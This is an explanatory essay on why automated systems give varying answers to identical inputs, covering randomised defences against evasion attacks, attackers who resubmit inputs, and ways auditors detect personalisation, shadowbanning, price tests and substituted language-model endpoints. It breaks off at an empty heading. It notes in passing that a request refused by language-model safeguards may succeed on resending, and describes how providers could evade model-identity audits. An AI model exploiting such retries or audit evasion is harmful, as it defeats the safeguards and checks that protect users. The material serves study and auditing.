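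The visible safeguards did improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an update cut biology handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic expected far fewer interruptions for people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. By its own later standard, most of the original biology handovers had been unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the next version, reports that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards also produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Complaints may not have caused these improvements, since Anthropic also had its logs to work from, but two months of annoyed users probably gave it a reason to hurry.

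Even an operator with good records can take a while to notice a mistake. In 2010 Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players over two weeks. A game update had changed a file on the players' disks so that it no longer matched the copy running in memory, and Valve's software flagged the difference as tampering. The players knew they were banned and protested, and Valve lifted the bans and gave them a free game. If Valve had instead quietly reduced the damage their shots did, many of them would probably have thought they were just playing badly.

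## Why identical inputs get different answers, and what that does to an attacker

Many systems give different outputs to identical inputs, a property called non-determinism, so someone who suspects a silent intervention can't reliably confirm it by sending the same request twice and comparing the answers. Some of this variation is a side effect of how a system runs, and operators add some on purpose to confuse attackers. Added noise can make a search for the threshold much longer, but it can also let through an input that the system usually blocks.

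### Accidental variation

Chatbots give different answers to the same prompt mainly because of sampling, which is picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another has 0.3, about three answers in ten will continue with the second token, and everything after it may differ too. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

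In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test on an open model with 235 billion parameters. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

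Identical inputs get different answers because computers round the numbers they add. Suppose a computer keeps only the first three digits of any number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions still matters. A company that runs a language model processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the chips add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of a probability. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first.

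Engineers can prevent this by making the chips add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, a group that develops software for running language models, reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. That is still a large slowdown for a benefit few customers would notice, so most operators will probably leave the variation in.

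Rounding matters much less in a spam filter than in a chatbot. It changes the filter's decision only when a message's score is almost exactly at the threshold, whereas a chatbot magnifies tiny differences because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

Answers can also differ when two requests look identical to the sender but are not identical to the system. Facebook may have lowered one account's rate limit after an earlier suspicion, and Gmail takes account of what a recipient has reported as spam. Companies also run experiments that give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. Two people in different groups could then get different answers for weeks, while each sees consistent behaviour. An unannounced update instead changes everyone's answers at about the same time. Repeating a request many times from one account averages out sampling and rounding, but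 it doesn't reveal an experiment, and it gives a misleading average if an update arrives halfway through.

### Randomness as a defence

Deliberate randomness is an old idea in spam filtering and intrusion detection. In 2006, Barreno and others suggested that a filter could use its confidence as a probability, according to the survey in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018). A message that seemed 80% likely to be legitimate would then get through 80% of the time. This makes the boundary harder for attackers to find, but it also causes mistakes when nobody is attacking. Another early design, tested on spam, kept 100 ways of weighting the results of several models and picked one at random each time.

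*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) applies the idea to filters made of decision trees. Yang and Chen trained 100 trees in the ordinary way on emails described by 57 features. Nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, so a spammer could concentrate on those nine. They then trained trees that relied less on the same few features, and had the filter pick a random subset of these trees for each decision.

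They illustrate the benefit with a spam filter that has three small decision trees. A spammer can fool the first tree with one change, reducing the share of dollar signs in the message. If the filter takes a majority vote of all three trees, two changes are enough. If it picks two trees and lets the message through only when both classify it as legitimate, the spammer may need three changes.

Some of this gain comes from requiring both trees to agree, which a filter could do without randomness. The two changes that fool the majority also fool one of the three possible pairs of trees. If the filter picked each pair equally often, a spammer who made only those two changes could send the same message repeatedly and expect about a third of the copies to arrive.

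### What it costs to average out noise

Suppose a filter adds random noise to every score it shows, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the noise) of 0.05. An attacker wants to know which of two versions of a message scores lower, and their true scores are 0.60 and 0.61. Two queries would be enough if there were no noise, but with it, querying each version once gives the right answer only about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

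The attacker can send each version n times and average the results. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the truth, is 0.05/√n for each version and 0.05 × √(2/n) for the difference between them. If the attacker wants the true difference to be two standard errors, then

0.01 = 2 × 0.05 × √(2/n),

which gives n = 200. The comparison takes 400 queries instead of two, and the attacker then picks the right version about 98% of the time. The cost rises with the square of the precision. A difference of 0.005 would take 800 queries per version, but a difference of 0.05 would take only eight.

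This last figure suggests that an attacker might respond by comparing versions that differ more. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this contest with image classifiers. Their defence adds a little random noise to each image before the model scores it. They found that its effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the changes the attacker makes between queries. Their mathematical bound on the number of queries an attack needs rises almost sixfold when the noise is as large as those changes, and about 230-fold when it is ten times as large.

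Byun, Go and Kim (2021) claimed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a little noise could neutralise most attacks of this kind. Qin and colleagues argue that this overestimates small noise because it overlooks attackers who make larger changes. In one of their tests, the gradient-estimating method of Ilyas and colleagues almost never failed when the attacker's changes were as large as the noise. However, an attacker can't keep increasing the changes, because the gradient estimate gets worse as they grow. On a set of photographs, making the changes five times larger raised the method's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

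They also tested attackers who repeat each query and average the answers. With a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph, a method that alters square patches of the picture failed 35.3% of the time when it sent each query once and 17.1% when it sent each query ten times. The method of Ilyas and colleagues failed slightly more often with repeats (78.1% instead of 76.2%), because it used queries to make each answer more precise and had fewer left for moving towards its goal. An attacker can do better by accepting many answers that are right only a little more than half the time, as long as the errors cancel out over the whole search.

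In those tests, the changes made by the second method were only a twentieth the size of the noise, which favoured the defence. When the attackers could choose the best size and number of repeats against another classifier, the noise stopped the square-patch method only 10.1% of the time and the other method 24.5% of the time. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.9% to 73.0%, or 19,000 more mistakes per million photographs. Combining the noise with a model trained to resist attacks stopped the square-patch method 38.6% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 58.15%. Noise slows attacks, but these results give little support for relying on it alone.

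### When the answer is only yes or no

The loan applicant searching for her limit sees only the lender's decisions, not the scores. Suppose the lender adds noise of 0.05 to each score before comparing it with the threshold of 0.3. Her request for $5,000 has a true score of 0.29, so the lender should approve it, but the noise causes a refusal 42% of the time. If her first try is refused, she will follow the halving method and search below $5,000, so all her later requests will be in the wrong half of the range. She would have to repeat the $5,000 request about 160 times to be reasonably confident which side of the threshold it falls on.

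But if she repeated a request, the share of approvals would also show roughly how far she is from the threshold, which a fixed threshold hides. With noise, the lender would approve a request that scored 0.31 about 42% of the time and practically never approve one that scored 0.95. Ilyas and colleagues had to add noise to their own queries to get this kind of information, but a lender that randomises its decisions gives it to anyone who can ask often enough.

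Sethi and colleagues tested this with a filter that randomised its answers, using its confidence as a probability. They attacked it on five datasets, including phishing pages and the mouse movements of bots. The attacker first sent test inputs to learn what the filter accepted, then produced attacks based on them. Randomising the answers reduced the attacks' success by 22.9% on average, because some of the test inputs had been accepted only by chance. When the attacker instead sent each test input five times and kept only those accepted every time, the attacks recovered 16.7%. That left the randomised filter with an advantage of about 5% over one with no randomness, though the attacker also needed five times as many test queries.

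### An attacker who tries the same thing again

An attacker who has a promising input may not need to learn more about the system. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker who resubmits the same input until it gets through. They call this weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something.

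If a system with random answers catches a forbidden input with probability p on each independent attempt, it catches all N attempts with probability pᴺ. Even a very good system is therefore likely to miss the input at least once fairly quickly. The table shows what happens when p is 99%.

| Attempts | Caught every time | Gets through at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
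| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

A system with fixed answers could have the same 99% accuracy, but it would always catch the same 99 out of 100 forbidden inputs and miss the other one. An attacker whose input is among the 99 would gain nothing by repeating it and would have to change it. Small variants tend to get similar scores, so a hundred of them usually give the attacker a much lower chance of success than a hundred independent attempts would. Repetition also matters for the safeguards on language models, where a request that fails once may succeed when somebody sends it again.

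How much randomisation helps depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who emails the same malicious attachment to 100 employees needs only one copy to arrive, and doesn't need to know which one did. A bulk spammer cares about the total number delivered. If a million copies of an advert go through a randomised filter that catches 99% of them, about 10,000 will arrive. A fixed filter will stop all million or none, depending on the wording. The randomised filter always lets some copies through, but it also prevents a single message from reaching everybody.

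Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared the original, which draws new noise each time, with a version that reuses the same noise patterns. When attackers could repeat their attempts, the original was less secure in every setting they tried, including the 100 copies per image that its inventors had used. Voting over more copies makes the answers more consistent, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

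They then tested whether randomness had been protecting the images. This time the attacker had white-box access and could compute gradients. For randomised smoothing, fixed noise protected as well as fresh noise once the vote included about five copies. A second defence was almost equally strong with fixed or fresh randomness. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model, which should remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. The figures show the share of attacked images that the system still classified correctly.

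| Noise used by DiffPure | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| A new random pattern every time | 88% |

Cycling through three fixed patterns worked as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, and recommend that designers avoid randomness whenever they can. They seem right about the cleaning, but a designer who took the advice literally and used one pattern would lose 21 percentage points. Some variation clearly helped, even though it didn't have to be unpredictable. Three patterns might be a good compromise, because someone who keeps resubmitting the same image gets only three different chances. An attack designed for all three patterns might still do better than the standard one in this test.

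The results of Qin and Lucas are compatible because they concern different stages of an attack. Noise makes it harder to find an input that works, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can only query the system. But once an attacker has an input that works occasionally, the same noise makes it worth sending again.

Randomness can also hide a weakness from the operator's testers, since an attack may fail because of the noise and not because the model is sound. Lucas and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who keep the randomness also provide a version with fixed answers, so that testers can try every point on a grid of small changes to an image. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a defence that other researchers had already broken. One run of a standard gradient attack found 63% of the images they knew to be vulnerable, while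 the grid search found 95%.

### Do limits on attempts solve the problem?

An operator could object that nobody gets 100 attempts without penalty. Lucas and colleagues do assume that queries are cheap and carry little risk, which is not true everywhere. On Facebook, an account's seventh violation brought a restriction. An input that the system catches 99% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting through in seven attempts, and an attacker who wanted 100 attempts would need about 15 accounts.

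Limiting queries also makes noise more effective against a search, because each repeated query uses up part of the allowance. But an operator can limit queries without adding noise, so noise should be judged by what it adds to a system that already has a limit. If each attacker gets ten queries and that is too few to find the threshold anyway, noise adds no protection and only gives people with a nearly good input more chances to pass. Noise is most useful when the limit is high enough for a search without noise but too low for one that has to average noise out, which may be the case at several hundred queries.

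A limit on attempts works only if the operator can recognise the attacker. A limit per account probably wouldn't stop an opponent with thousands of accounts, like the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation. Attempts by email are also hard to limit, because each recipient is a new attempt and a legitimate newsletter goes to thousands of people. Operators can store their first answer and return it whenever the same input arrives, but changing one pixel makes the input new. Some systems look for near copies, but Feng and colleagues showed how attackers can get past them.

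Limits on retries also hurt honest users. If a randomised filter wrongly blocks a picture 10% of the time, the user can post it again, and the chance of being blocked twice in a row is only 1%. A fixed filter that wrongly blocks a picture will block it every time. Being able to retry is the one advantage that randomness gives honest users, and a strict limit takes some of it away.

### Random rules for honest applicants

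Honest people also change their behaviour to suit a rule, as Ghalme and colleagues' simulated borrowers did. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, asked whether a random rule could keep them from wasting effort this way. In one of their examples, people have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more qualify. Raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of approval, and doesn't make anyone better qualified.

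Suppose there is one loan applicant at each score and the lender sets a fixed threshold of 52. The applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores to reach it. The applicant at 49 doesn't, because doing so would cost her as much as the loan is worth. The lender makes no mistakes, but the applicants at 50 and 51, who were both qualified, have together spent the value of one loan on gaming.

Now suppose the lender approves everyone at 51 or above, approves applicants at 50 two-thirds of the time, and approves applicants at 49 one-third of the time. An extra point raises the chance of approval by at most a third and costs a third of the loan's value, so nobody gains by gaming. On average, the lender makes a third of a mistake by refusing the applicant at 50 and another third by approving the one at 49. If a mistake is as bad as wasting the value of one loan, the random rule does less total harm than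 the fixed one. Braverman and Garg proved that, when costs meet a few simple conditions, the rule that does the least total harm is one that gives nobody a reason to change their score.

Their model has only one score, but *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the argument to any number of features. The best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a lender can always put all the probability on the fixed one. It can be more accurate when there are two equally good but imperfect rules that applicants can't game at the same time. For instance, one rule might count credit cards and the other look at savings. An applicant who can fake only one would have to guess which rule the lender will use, and might decide that faking isn't worth the effort.

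In both models, the lender publishes its probabilities, and only the result of each draw is unknown until the lender decides. A random rule like this works even if applicants know how the system works. Braverman and Garg note that secrecy is impractical anyway, because information tends to leak.

However, the lender has a reason to cheat. Once nobody is gaming the random rule, every score is honest, and the lender could get every decision right by secretly using a fixed threshold of 50. An applicant who gets only one decision couldn't tell the difference. Braverman and Garg showed that this incentive exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They also point out that the law may require a lender to treat applicants with the same details the same way, which would rule out the random rule.

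They suggest making the information noisier and leaving the rule fixed. A regulator could do this by restricting what information lenders may look at, which is easier to enforce than a promise to decide at random. In their examples, two groups are equally well qualified, but one can raise its scores more easily. A lender that sets one threshold to suit everyone makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whichever group can raise its scores more easily. With the right amount of noise in the scores, the lender is equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases makes fewer mistakes overall.

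## How auditors measure a system whose answers vary

An attacker needs to get past a randomised filter only once, but an auditor who sees two people get different answers can't yet tell whether the system treated them differently or varies its answers for everyone.

### The noise floor

In late 2012 and early 2013, researchers measured how much Google and Bing personalised their search results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) is the full version of the work, which was first published in 2013. The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches each through their own server. For each search, the server ran the same search at the same moment from two new accounts with almost no history.

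The search engine had no basis for treating the two new accounts differently, so any difference between their results was noise. The team used this difference between identical requests as a noise floor and counted only differences above it. On average, the share of results that differed between a real user and a new account was higher than the share that differed between the two new accounts, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. If 10% of Google's results had differed between the new accounts, 21.7% would have differed between a real user and a new account. An auditor with only one new account would have attributed the full 21.7% to personalisation, nearly twice its true effect.

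The team also removed as much noise as they could beforehand. They sent every search to the same data centre, since different ones can return different results. They waited 11 minutes between searches because one Google search could affect the results of the next for about ten minutes. For example, someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the local one.

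To find out what caused the personalisation, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect. The test for gender used one male account, one female, one marked "other" and a second female account as the control. Each made the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. Of the features they tested, including age, browser and search history, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. Noise could still have hidden a smaller effect, and an invented search history may influence Google less than a real one built up over years.

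One control account may not be enough if the company is running an experiment. If Google were trying a new ranking on a tenth of accounts, there would be an 8% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) that both female accounts got the old ranking and the male account got the new one. The difference in results would look like an effect of gender for as long as the experiment lasted. An auditor can avoid this mistake by using several accounts of each kind.

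### How many trials are enough

If an auditor sends 300 different legitimate messages through a spam filter and all of them arrive, the filter's false-positive rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result too unlikely to be luck. When there are no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 messages with no failures.

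The messages have to be different. If the auditor sends 30 messages ten times each to a filter that always gives the same answer to the same message, the test counts as only 30 trials, and the true rate could be almost 10%.

Comparing two groups takes far more trials. Say a lender wrongly refuses 2% of qualified applicants from one district and 3% from another. The number of applications the auditor needs from each district is roughly

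n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the districts are really equal. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is about 3,800. With 300 applications per district, the auditor would expect six wrongful refusals in one and nine in the other, and would detect the difference only about one time in eight. If the rates were 20% and 30%, about 290 applications per district would be enough.

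Few lenders would let an outsider submit 7,600 invented applications. Auditors therefore have the best chance of detecting a difference when it is large or when they can collect a lot of data from the system.

### Was it a bug?

Twitter had plenty of public data. In July 2018 it denied shadowbanning users and attributed some of the restrictions they had noticed to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) made this explanation testable. If a bug hits users at random, the restricted accounts should be spread evenly over the site.

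In April 2020, a team checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions that an outsider can detect. Twitter could leave an account out of its search suggestions, leave it out of search results even when someone typed the exact name, or replace its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. A person could confirm each case by hand, so false alarms were unlikely, but the team may have missed restrictions that nobody knew how to detect.

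They started from several kinds of account and followed replies and retweets outwards, collecting a neighbourhood of up to 1,123 accounts around each starting account. The share of restricted accounts was 2.34% around randomly chosen users and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

At the overall rate of 2.34%, a neighbourhood of 703 accounts should contain about 16 restricted ones, but one had about 319. If a bug restricted accounts at random, the probability of this would be around 10⁻³¹⁵, so it can't be a fluke from searching through 947 neighbourhoods. Accounts that interacted with a restricted account were also restricted 9.3% of the time, about four times the overall rate. A model in which restrictions spread from neighbour to neighbour fitted the data much better than the random-bug model did.

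This is strong evidence against a bug that affects everyone with equal probability, but most bugs don't affect users so evenly. A faulty spam classifier that mistook one community's slang for spam would also produce clusters. Deliberate enforcement would too, since people who break the same rules often talk to each other. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore ruled out the simplest version of Twitter's explanation, but could not show that Twitter had restricted anyone on purpose. Their random sample also left out everyone who joined after late 2015.

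### Shoppers with the same basket

Prices in a shopping app can change from day to day, so two customers who shop a week apart can't tell from their receipts whether the app treated them differently. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, volunteers shopped at the same time. In September 2025, 437 people took part in five tests of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. In each test, they put the same 18 to 20 items from one shop into their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices. They chose pickup in the Safeway tests and entered the shop's address for delivery in the Target tests, so the distance to their homes couldn't affect the prices.

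Of the items, 74% had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on who viewed it.

The study had no pairs of identical accounts, but the pattern of prices provided similar evidence. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and people in the same group saw the same price for every item. Such matches would be very rare if Instacart had drawn each price separately for each shopper. With 15 items that each had two equally likely prices, two shoppers would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching on all 15. Instacart must have been sorting people into groups, and it confirmed that it assigned customers to price tests at random. It also wrote in its marketing that "End shoppers are not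 aware that they're in an experiment."

Instacart denied using personal or demographic data for these tests. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender and income and found no meaningful differences, which fits the denial but can't prove it. The comparison covered only the 193 participants who had sent complete and correct screenshots. If basket totals typically vary by 2.5% from person to person, a surcharge on 20 of these participants would have to average about 1.7% for the researchers to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

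Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which seems too high as a typical cost. It is about 7% of the family's annual grocery bill, which appears to be the gap between the most and least expensive baskets. To lose that much, a family would have to be in the most expensive group every time and be compared with a family always in the least expensive one. If Instacart assigns people at random for each test, much of the difference should average out over a year.

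The main finding doesn't depend on that estimate, and it had an effect. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Fortune, 2025).

### Which model is answering?

Many companies sell access to the same openly available language models, such as Meta's Llama. A company could save money by quantizing the model (rounding its parameters so that they take up less memory) or by secretly using a smaller one. Customers see only the answers, which vary even when the model stays the same.

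Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that builds the noise floor into the comparison. They ran Meta's published model themselves, collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and collected the same number from the company's service. Then they measured how similar the answers were, position by position. If S is the average share of characters that match between two answers to the same prompt, the distance between the models is

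S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service).

If answers match in 20% of positions both within each set and between the two, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0. If the service's answers instead match one another in 35% of positions and match the reference answers in 22%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.35 − 0.44 = 0.11. The team compared the reference model with itself many times to find out how large the distance gets by chance. In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time.

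In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints run by nine companies (an endpoint is an address where a company serves a model). The test flagged 11 of them, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. At the 1% error rate they used, fewer than one false alarm would be expected if all 31 were faithful. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's model about as much as an OpenAI model did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

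A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, and the test doesn't show what the company changed. A dishonest company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this tactic, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is more robust to it.

Hidden instructions are a greater problem for these tests. A provider can change the advertised model's answers by adding a system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the customer's message. In experiments for *AgentProv* (2026), an added prompt caused the test by Gao and colleagues to reject genuine models 67% of the time, and the rank-based test to reject them 53% of the time. These tests correctly detect that the service differs from the reference, but a customer who takes the result as proof of a swapped model would often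 be wrong.

More recent audits therefore try to identify the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the seller intended.

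*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". If most models answer "lavender" and one answers "petrichor", that one is likely to answer "petrichor" again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then picked the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time.

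He then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and 92 matched the model they claimed to be. One of the other four was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unclear. The fourth, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be Google's Gemma 4. When asked its name, it answered Gemma in two of three attempts. The token counts on the bill were better evidence, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. Within a week, the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

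The two audits tested different things, so 4 mismatches out of 96 does not show an improvement on 11 out of 31. When Parikh tested whether each endpoint differed from others that served the same model, 22 did, and 18 of those still had the right identity. His method always returns one of the 94 models it covers, so it cannot identify any other model. A provider who has read the paper could also evade the test by sending the published questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

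### Did Claude Code get worse?

A customer can also test whether a service has changed by using its earlier answers as the reference. This test needs a noise floor too. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers repeated 100 identical requests for rankings a day later, and 78 produced the same ranking. In a further test, typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so almost all of the disagreement between days was ordinary variation rather than a change in the model.

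In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. They described it as forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent, but the symptoms varied widely depending on when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 23 April Anthropic publicly attributed the problems to three separate changes.

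On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature that cleared old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later step, until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. (These dates come from Anthropic's post as quoted by the blog gu-log (2026).) The third change was a single line in the system prompt, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, according to another blog, ice-ice-bear (2026). Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

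Willison (2026) concluded the next day that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". gu-log adds that nobody had deliberately weakened the model, which is a bit generous, because Anthropic chose to reduce the default amount of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic's own tests had shown that this gave slightly worse results on most tasks, and the company had judged the extra speed worth the drop in quality.

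The overlap explains why users found it hard to say exactly what had got worse. Someone who compared 1 March with 1 April could have been measuring two changes at once. A colleague who had set the reasoning level by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed neither. The two could have disagreed even though each described their own experience accurately.

The prompt change would have been especially hard to detect. If it cut Claude Code's completion rate on programming tasks from 70% to 67%, then by the formula above, a user would need about 3,800 tasks before the change and as many after it to detect the drop. Repeating the same tasks in both periods would reduce that number, but a user who hadn't saved any tasks from February couldn't do this in April.

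Automatic monitoring can solve the problem of missing records. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and average the probabilities the model returns for it. Their method can detect a single step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier tests. Many services don't reveal probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model visibly shifts how often each token appears. The researchers tested this on 131 endpoints.

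If Anthropic's account is right, neither method would have explained the trouble with Claude Code. Anthropic said the models and its API were unaffected. A monitor on the API could have supported that claim, but the faults were in the software around the model. Users would have had to run regular tests in Claude Code itself, with both default and fixed settings, to catch them.

### A decision that nobody can repeat

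All of these audits rely on many observations, but a person who wants to challenge a decision usually has only one. The loan applicant whose request scored 0.29 against a threshold of 0.30, for example, still had a 42% chance of refusal because of the noise the lender added. If she complains about a refusal and an investigator resubmits her application, the lender will probably approve it. But neither an approval nor a second refusal would prove whether the first decision was correct.

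A log could settle the matter by showing, for example, that the model scored her at 0.29, the noise added 0.03, and the total of 0.32 exceeded the threshold. She would then know that random noise caused her rejection, and could argue about whether a lender should be allowed to reject people that way. The lender doesn't have to store every random draw if it keeps the seed, a starting number from which software can regenerate the same series of random numbers.

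For a language model, the seed may not be enough to reproduce an answer, since other customers' requests can affect the rounding. The operator should save the original answer and any scores so that an investigator doesn't have to recreate them. It also needs to record the input as the system received it, the version of each model and rule, the thresholds, and the state of the person's account. If Facebook blocked a post because of a lowered rate limit, testing the same post after the limit has returned to normal won't show why it was blocked.

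A model's name is a poor substitute for a version record. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) argues that researchers who use hosted models are measuring a particular combination of provider, model, task and time. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found have since closed, so nobody can recreate the original conditions of an experiment that used one of those four.

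Even a complete log records only what happened, but an applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her needs to know what would have happened with a different one. If the lender has kept the old model, an investigator can run her application through it twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores before any noise is added. This might show whether the postcode lowered her score, which even thousands of test applications submitted from outside could not show.

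## What an external auditor can establish at each level of access

Most auditors can't rerun an old application through the lender's model. Some get a list of past decisions, some can submit test applications, and a few can inspect the model. The table shows what auditors could learn about the lender from each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
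| Past decisions | Approval rates in the records supplied | Whether the records are complete, and what another postcode would have changed |
| Test queries | Whether a change of postcode alters the decisions tested | Untested cases, and which component is responsible |
| Scores or other partial internals | Effects too small to change a decision | How the model produces them |
| The whole model | How the model uses the postcode | Whether customers get this model, and what other code does with its score |
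| Documents and training data | What the company knew, tested and chose | How the finished model behaves |

### Past decisions

An auditor who has only past decisions must trust whoever selected them. Fairness checks often use the gap in approval rates between two groups, and a dishonest lender could publish a selection of real decisions in which the gap is small. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, worked out how to make such a selection without arousing suspicion.

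Their imaginary lender measures income on a scale from 0 to 1. It approves members of a favoured group above 0.3 and everyone else above 0.5. Incomes are spread evenly, so it approves 70% of the favoured group and 50% of the other. The lender then publishes 200 of its 1,000 decisions as evidence of fairness. If it picks 60 approvals and 40 refusals from each group, both appear to have an approval rate of 60%.

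A careless selection would include suspiciously many low-income people from the favoured group. The lender can avoid this by taking the extra refusals from applicants who only just missed the cut-off. Fukuchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the least conspicuous selection, and compared the result with 200 other applicants whose incomes and groups the auditor knew. When the lender aimed for an approval rate of 60%, a standard statistical test flagged the selection about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest sample. They also selected 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records so that the racial gap was much smaller but the selection looked no more unusual than a random one.

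The trick fails if the auditor draws the sample, but the auditor then needs some assurance that the lender's list of decisions is complete.

### Test queries

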